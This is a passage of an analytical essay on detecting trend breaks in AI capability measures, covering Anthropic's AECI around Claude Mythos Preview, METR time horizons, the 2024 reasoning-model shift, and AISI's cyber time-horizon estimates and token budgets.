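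F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and n is the number of results. The 2 and the 4 appear because each line has two coefficients. With 12 models, F must exceed about 4.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means S must be at least 2.1 times S₁ + S₂.

Chow's test is valid only if the analyst picks the date without looking at the results. In practice, people notice a bend and then test for a break there. Any noisy series has a date at which chance makes it look most bent, and a search will find that date. Donald Andrews, in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), worked out how much stricter the test must be after a search. With two coefficients and a search over the middle 70% of the data, F has to exceed about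 5.9 instead of 3.0. Those figures assume a large sample and a series without a trend, so they are only a guide for a dozen AI models. Still, an analyst who searches for the date and then applies the ordinary limit will report too many breaks.

Analysts can instead date a break by an outside event, such as the release of o1-preview in September 2024. This is better than reading the date off a chart, because the release date depends on what developers did rather than on the scores. The choice is still not fully independent of the scores, since analysts settled on that release after seeing them climb.

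Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks at unknown dates in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, and further tests show whether another break is worth adding. Each segment the breaks create must contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%. If the data cover 12 models, 15% is fewer than two models, and a line fits any two points exactly. The method is therefore of little use when the suspected break is at the newest model, which is when a forecaster most wants an answer.

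The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) takes a different route. It scores each curve by its error plus a penalty for every number the analyst had to estimate:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, and the curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. Adding a bend to a straight line requires two more parameters, γ and τ. With 12 models, the bend must therefore cut the squared error by at least 34% to be preferred, and adding a level shift as well raises that threshold to 46%. Epoch AI used the BIC to decide whether its piecewise curve should have a break. The BIC counts τ as one ordinary parameter, although choosing the date freely lets a curve fit noise more closely than an ordinary parameter would. The BIC also tends to favour smooth acceleration over a bend when the two fit equally well, because a quadratic curve needs only one extra parameter.

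The most relevant test for forecasting is out-of-sample prediction, which means hiding the later results and trying to predict them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to results from the earliest models and predicted all the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose the average error up to six months ahead as its main measure. It also dropped single results to see whether a different curve ranked first, and treated a curve as one of the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials.

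This penalises curves that only fit noise, but it cannot reveal a break before it happens. A piecewise curve fitted to data from before τ is the same as the old line, so its forecasts miss by as much. They improve only once the data include several later models that follow the new slope.

### Anthropic's index in April 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how these difficulties combine in a real decision. Anthropic had reason to look for a break because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. If overall progress had not sped up, the company could rule out that AI was speeding it up, but any speed-up would need explaining.

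Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then took only the Anthropic models that had set a new high score and fitted one line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one.

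The estimated slope after the break varied widely with where the break was placed, because there was little data after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after the break covered only two months and two models.

A pure level shift could produce much the same pattern. Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. If an analyst treats that jump as a change in slope, progress looks 3.6 times as fast as before over a two-month window, 2.3 times over four months and 1.4 times over a full year. A real slope change that began in February 2026 would also give a higher ratio for the later breakpoint, so the ratios alone can't distinguish a level shift from a slope change.

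The method adds a bias by dropping any model that fails to beat the previous best. An unusually high score stays on the frontier line, while an ordinary score that follows it is removed. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few results helped to estimate its score, and the estimate had wide error bars. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score.

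Anthropic ran what it called a walk-forward analysis to guard against seeing a break in every new release. It recalculated the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether each model had looked like a break when it was new. If most had, the departure at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic describes this check but gives no separate figures for it.

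Anthropic's frontier line contained eight models up to Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview departed further from its trend than any of them, that would be limited evidence of a break, because the newest of nine models would depart furthest by chance one time in nine. The size of the departure also matters, but there were too few earlier models to show how often a departure of that size occurs.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. According to its system card, it was about 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual margin of error. Because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rule excluded it from the slope calculation. The result was consistent with Mythos Preview being one unusual model, but Opus 4.7 belonged to a different family. If Mythos Preview scored high because it was the first of a larger kind of model, an Opus model on the old line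 could not show whether the next Mythos model would return to that line.

### How long confirmation took

A change in slope takes time to detect. Suppose models' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, a new frontier model arrives every two months, and the slope has risen by 12 points a year, which would nearly double the old AECI trend. The table gives the standard error of the new slope (the typical error in estimating it) for an analyst who already knows the date of the break.

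| Time since the break | Models on the new line | Standard error (points a year) | The 12-point rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

Analysts usually accept a result only if it is at least two standard errors. In this favourable case that takes about six months, or longer if they must also find the date of the break or if the benchmarks are too easy for the newest models.

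The real case took longer. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still judged that its models did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report with a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the later estimates, which went from at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

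The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

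Other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. At 1.1 there is hardly a break, so the choice of method matters more here than the random error that the confidence interval describes. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Drawing also on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, METR judged that the rate on well-specified tasks was about twice the old one, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

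This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The scores of the internal models that METR added continue above that jump, which suggests that the rate itself changed. Outside forecasters had only the public scores, so even in the autumn they could not have ruled out a single jump.

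A jump and a slope change may both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart with different models and dates. One version has a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later raises that figure to 1.69. These are informal fits to a chart with wide error bars, but they show how a formula that allows for a jump can fit part of a 1.9-fold slope as a jump instead. For a distant threshold, the forecast date would then be later than the 1.9 figure suggests.

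If the faster trend began in October 2025, the first clear sign of it came after six months and the strongest public confirmation after thirteen. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would have left the old trend line about eleven months behind after a year. METR chose the October date after seeing the later results.

Rules that depend on the pace of progress can take effect late if a break in the trend is recognised late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's current policy partly allows for this problem, because the company can declare its acceleration threshold met when it either observes or expects a doubling of the pace (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating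 AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic did so in an amended securities filing on 10 November because of what it expected from future models, which was earlier than a rule based only on observed progress would have required.

### A slope does not name its cause

Both δ and γ describe the path of the scores, and many different events could produce the same values. In April Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped much. The company called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It added that when staff looked into early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contributions proved smaller than claimed. In some cases it had reliably carried out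 a plan that a person had specified.

In its later account, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI assistance explains most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted more than half of the most informative evidence. One company researcher quoted by METR preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, according to dprkay, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

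A forecaster can test a proposed cause of a break by checking whether it is large enough to explain the break. In April, Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would make progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require staff to be about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the reported gain.

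Cotra estimates a much lower requirement. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the whole acceleration must come from better algorithms, which she estimates would need to improve two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, in the form √(labour × compute). With compute growing as before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

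Anthropic staff now informally report about a twelvefold uplift. That is enough to explain a doubling under Cotra's assumptions but far too little under Anthropic's April estimate. The disagreement is mainly about how far extra labour can make up for limited compute, and the AECI slope does not help resolve it. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, so the twelvefold figure is weak support for either side.

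Neither of the causes that Anthropic and METR name is clearly a new training method. Human researchers may have found one, but the public evidence does not show this, and AI assistance could speed up work on every part of a model. The bend in the AECI is therefore a poor guide to how a training shift like the one in 2024 affects a trend. Forecasters need evidence beyond the trend line to attribute a bend to such a shift. They could compare two models built on the same pretrained base, one with the new training and one without, or check whether the gains are larger on the kinds of task that developers trained for.

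## Autonomy: did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's time horizons are the longest public record of progress towards autonomous work. Since the start of 2024, they have doubled more than twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a similar speed-up. The cause is harder to establish, because developers changed several things within a few months, and some estimates date the speed-up to before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

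### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because those models would have needed a substantially different scaffold. It then calculated the doubling time from three starting dates. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets, but METR did not publish one for the shortest period.

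| Period | Doubling time, new suite | Doubling time, old suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 109 days |

A single line can hide a recent change because it averages the rate over the whole period. Suppose a horizon doubles every eight months for five years and then every four months for two more, with models released at a steady pace. One straight line through all seven years gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. It fits well, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), but by the end the true horizon is almost three times as long as the line implies, and the gap is widening.

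Kwa and colleagues reported an R² of 0.98 for METR's original line. This close fit was no evidence against a recent change, because the three models from before 2023 cover more than half of the period and strongly influence the slope of the line fitted to the whole period.

The change was hard to see at first. The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) excluded the shortest tasks when it compared growth from 2023 to early 2025 with growth since 2019. The two matched to within 11%.

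Researchers still estimate the doubling time from different periods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 131 days, because the period behind that estimate better matches the time in which people have applied frontier models to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the doubling time since 2024, about three months, and infers that by mid-2028 models will complete tasks that take human experts several months. Over two years, these doubling times multiply a horizon by about 11, 48 and 256, respectively.

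### A 16-hour horizon, forecast from early 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, so a horizon of 16 hours was four doublings away. The table shows when the horizon would reach 16 hours at each rate, and when it would reach 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues used as a month of human work.

| Doubling time | 16 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
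| 196 days | April 2027 | February 2029 |
| 131 days | August 2026 | October 2027 |
| 89 days | February 2026 | December 2026 |

In March 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was 13 months before the date projected from the full trend and about a month after the date projected from the fastest one.

The near match at 89 days is not a successful forecast. METR estimated that slope with later data, including several models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody could have used it in February 2025. The miss at 196 days is fairer evidence, because METR published a similar estimate in March 2025.

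Measurement error could explain some of the miss. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human task times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out a cut of 60%. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 60% below 16 hours, growth at the 196-day rate would still not have reached it until August 2026.

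The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. The time horizon would reach 16 hours in November 2026 if it started at 106 minutes and grew at the old rate. It would get there by March 2026 only if both estimates were wrong by these large amounts, in the directions that favour the old rate. The old rate was therefore probably too slow, although the size of the error is uncertain.

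### How much comes from the measurement

The new task suite made the trend steeper. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

The speed-up also appears on the old tasks, though, where the rate since 2024 was 3.4 doublings a year, compared with 1.9 over the whole period. On the new tasks it was 4.1. About two-thirds of the measured speed-up therefore appeared before METR changed the suite. This comparison is approximate because METR used fewer models for the new estimates.

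Analysis choices increasingly affect horizon estimates for the newest models, which complete most of the available tasks. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The usual logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and raise the 50% horizon. When METR counted every task below 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though this change only improved the model's results.

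Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from five long machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be shorter than they appear, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

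Corrections of this kind would flatten the recent trend only slightly. At 89 days per doubling, the time horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the final value by 35%, the largest reduction METR got from a reasonable alternative curve, removes 0.6 of a doubling and raises the average doubling time to 96 days. A 60% cut would raise it to 106 days.

Another difficulty is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both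 are tenfold increases.

That flat range probably explains little of the speed-up, even though leading models crossed most of it during 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from METR's method, which suggests that METR's trend follows general ability on the suite rather than a quirk of the shorter tasks. The flat range also can't account for later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed 30 minutes and horizons continued to double about every 100 days over the following year.

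### Epoch AI's comparison of trends

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted AI progress. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

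Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four ways it prepared the data, which included using only record-setting models and using only the main numbered releases from three companies.

The three results overlap, however. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. A single straight line predicted the scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

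Epoch AI later repeated the ECI comparison with data from 1 September 2026. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models by 14.

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models stood 4.7 points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the steeper slope had added another 13.5 points, widening the gap to about 18. If the older line had continued, the index would not have reached its June 2026 level until spring 2029.

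Within two years, the change in slope therefore mattered more than the jump. A forecaster who had noticed the jump in 2024 and added 4.7 points to the old line would still have predicted far too little progress.

### Did the speed-up begin before o1-preview?

Some estimates put the break too early for reasoning models to have caused it. In an earlier analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two lines to the ECI and estimated the date where they met. The best fit put this date at 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval for the date of March 2023 to August 2024, which also ends before that release.

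Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024. Their slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. The ECI grew out of their work and uses much of the same data, so the two findings are not independent.

The method could explain why the date is so early. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fitted trend could bend but not jump. If scores actually jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, the best-fitting continuous trend would bend some months earlier, so that it had already risen part of the way by September. The September 2026 analysis fitted separate lines, and its reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024. A continuous trend would probably bend between February and September, and the April estimate falls in that range.

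But scores in the same data also suggest that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. Among models that Epoch AI doesn't class as reasoning models, the record rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next 12 months it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which is close to the later pace of reasoning models.

The apparent lack of progress in 2023 may be partly due to measurement error. The original GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of about 121 to 130, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the original's true score was closer to 121.9, there was some progress in 2023, though it was slow. Even so, non-reasoning models seem to have improved faster in 2024 than in 2023. Developers may have been using reinforcement learning on code before they released models that wrote out long chains of thought, or they may have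 improved their data. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and placed the break later, in October 2024, when the rate of progress rose by 40%. That date fits the release of o1-preview well, but METR's data are too noisy to date a change to within a few months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

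The early estimates are thus weak evidence that reasoning models had no effect, but stronger evidence that they were not the only cause of the speedup. Progress may have sped up in the first half of 2024, and reasoning models may then have added a jump and a steeper slope.

### What happens without a chain of thought

If written reasoning drove the speed-up, models that have to answer immediately should have improved more slowly. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and strict answer formats to stop the models from writing reasoning before the answer. They then calculated a 50% time horizon as METR does.

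Without a chain of thought, the horizon doubled every 373 days and reached only about three minutes for GPT-5.5. When Ward and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question, the doubling time was 437 days. The trends with and without written reasoning separated after GPT-4, and they conclude that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning.

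At one doubling every 373 days, a horizon would grow about eightfold in the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Over almost the same period, METR's measured horizon grew more than 250-fold, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The 95% confidence interval for the 373-day estimate runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's long-run rate of 196 days. The interval for the token measure is narrower, at 341 to 571 days.
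- METR's tasks involve long software work with tools, whereas the new set includes many short questions. Part of the difference in growth may come from the tasks.
- Human times were not available for every benchmark, so Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of them. The trend was much the same on questions with measured times.
- Reasoning models may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once, because their training prepared them to think first.

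The test also removes all written reasoning, including the step-by-step answers that GPT-4 could already give when prompted. It shows that written reasoning matters, but not how much of the gain came from training models to reason. Ord compared two Claude models and found that most of the newer model's advantage came from using many more tokens productively. Together, the two results make the new training the most likely main cause of the faster trend.

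### Which part of the change, and for which tasks

The label "reasoning model" covers several changes. Epoch AI lists more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the reasoning tokens themselves, all of which arrived within a few months. Agentic training followed soon afterwards. Tools and agentic training may have had a separate effect, since progress did not speed up on WeirdML, where models can reason at length but cannot use outside tools. This is only weak evidence because there is so little early data.

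These parts all belong to the 2024 training shift, so how much each contributed matters little to whether the shift broke the trend. It matters more for forecasting how long the faster rate will last, because reinforcement learning compute, inference compute and the supply of agentic tasks have different limits.

The speed-up may also be narrower than a general rise in autonomy. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found a speed-up mostly cover fields where a program can check the answer. METR's post on its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports a doubling time of less than three months on SWE-bench Verified, where unit tests check the answers. The figure is less certain because the human times for that benchmark were estimates, but it shows how fast progress can be on tasks of this type.

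Progress may be slower on less well-defined work. In a discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one participant argued that reinforcement learning suits well-defined tasks better than realistic ones. That participant's impression was that the gap between models' skill at well-defined tasks and their usefulness on METR's own code was growing. More systematically, METR found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole piece of work and not only whether it passes automatic tests. But lower performance does not prove slower growth, and METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons.

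An autonomy threshold such as OpenAI's, which refers to whole software projects and to escaping detection, covers both checkable work and work that can't be easily checked. The 89-day doubling time applies only to the checkable work.

### Was it a speed-up or a rescue?

On a rival account, reasoning models replaced a trend that was running out, rather than accelerating a healthy one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning. Each part follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. They show mathematically that a product of several such curves can look exponential until the last one passes its midpoint. In their fit, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026.

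On this view, progress would have slowed without reasoning models, so their effect was larger than the difference between the old seven-month doubling time and the new one. Future progress is also less certain, because continued exponential growth would need another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its midpoint had passed in June 2025. Later results rule out that curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and leading models had horizons of roughly one and a half to two and a half hours in mid-2025, so the ceiling would be between three and five hours. Eight months later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The two-part account is harder to reject. Ge and colleagues offered it to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

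*METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepts that the speed-up was real but expects it to be temporary. It attributes much of the faster growth to the rapid increase in reinforcement learning compute, and predicts a slowdown during 2026 and a return to seven-month doublings by 2027. Two years of faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

Growth in the record ECI score did not slow in the first half of 2026. The record rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model set a new record between then and 1 September, when Epoch AI collected its data, but reasoning models had gone longer without one in early 2025. METR's time horizons cannot show whether growth slowed later in the year, because the series stopped in May 2026 with Mythos Preview, which was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

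## Cyber: estimates of the pace and how they were overtaken

Tests of hacking skill ran into the same limit as METR's series, with the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2025 how fast cyber skills were growing. In February 2026 it estimated a much faster rate, and by May two new models had exceeded both estimates. The apparent size of such a jump depends partly on how many tokens evaluators let a model use and whether they give credit for a partly successful attack.

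### AISI's two estimates

AISI measures time horizons on its "narrow cyber suite". In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

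In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, based on frontier models released since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies a horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. AISI had few models to fit in February and even fewer in November. It gives no starting date for the November fit, so part of the revision may come from a different choice of models.

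AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. But this check could not show whether later models would follow it. The next models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (announced in April) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, a rough calculation puts the eight-hour horizon in early 2029 at the November rate and in late summer 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time, within the token limit. This suggests that it reached a horizon of about eight hours or longer more than a year earlier than the faster rate projected, although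 the result doesn't establish an exact horizon.

AISI could not say how far ahead the two models were. Fitting a curve requires failures to show where success begins to fall, and the models rarely failed on the long tasks, the longest of which takes people 12 hours. AISI also had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, and a larger set of tasks might have included some that models find harder or easier.

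Both models were also ahead of trend on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, into a single index, the Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These results are only partly independent of AISI's tests, because the index includes them.

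Two developers beat the trend, so one unusual model can't fully explain the jump. But two results at the top of the scale aren't enough to show whether capabilities jumped once or are now growing faster, and AISI left the question open. It was also unsure how far the jump would spread. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers AISI's finding that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten. AISI cautioned that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

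### Independent estimates

*ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) had already applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, using models from the previous five years. Horizons were doubling about every five months, and the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters called the work a rough research note. A follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons*, lists the original's limits, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

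Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later ran a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours.

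| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Previous five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The different success rates matter little for this comparison. The 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same rate in AISI's November estimate, as they would if the success curve were equally steep for every model.

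As in METR's data, Lyptus's recent rate is faster than its rate over the whole period. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a doubling time of roughly 14 months before 2024. The recent period starts about nine months before o1-preview, so it is unclear from these figures whether reasoning models began the speed-up. The recent figure may also understate the latest pace. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, notes that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both of Lyptus's trend lines. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, from a period that begins with reasoning models, is also consistent with a faster recent pace.

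The two studies' time horizons are much less comparable than their doubling rates. Going from Peters's six minutes in mid-2025 to Lyptus's three hours in early 2026 takes five doublings in about eight months, or one every seven weeks. Neither study found a pace close to that in its own data, so much of the apparent leap must come from differences in tasks and test conditions, including the token budget.

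### How a token budget can produce a jump

When Lyptus raised the token limit from 2 million to 10 million for the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated.

Some of this gain may have come simply from retrying failed tasks. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, states that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. Some of those failures would become successes by luck, even with no extra tokens. Suppose that near its horizon the model always solves a third of the tasks, always fails another third and solves the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks. Retrying the failures would raise its success rate there from 50% to 58%. On a curve as steep as METR's, that would lengthen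 the horizon to about 4.6 hours. The larger budget would then explain about two-thirds of the 1.8 doublings, still more than six months of progress.

This is why AISI keeps its token limit fixed. If it had given new models 10 million tokens and old ones 2.5 million, its chart could have shown a jump of about a year with no improvement in the models. A fixed limit and a simple scaffold also keep the horizon measurable. AISI found that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons.

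However, the horizon understates what models can do, because the narrow suite caps them at 2.5 million tokens and an attacker with money to spend has no reason to stop there. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, forty times as many, and expects that results would improve further with more.

A fixed token cap can understate both models' horizons and how fast those horizons grow, because recent models gain the most from extra tokens. Suppose a larger budget would add one doubling to an older model's horizon and two to the horizon of a model released a year later. If the horizon grew by 2.5 doublings that year under the cap, it would have grown by 3.5 with the larger budget, and the doubling time would fall from 4.8 months to 3.4. The 2024 shift in training makes such an underestimate of growth more likely, since reinforcement learning taught models to use long reasoning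 well.

The token cap can also delay a success and then make it look sudden. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. The cap caused its failures on the sixth, which it solved on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. If the next model can solve that task with fewer tokens, the capped score will rise, even though GPT-5.5 could already solve the task without the cap.

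Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend with the same 2.5 million tokens as every other model in the comparison, so the models themselves must have improved, whether by solving harder problems or by using fewer tokens on the same ones.

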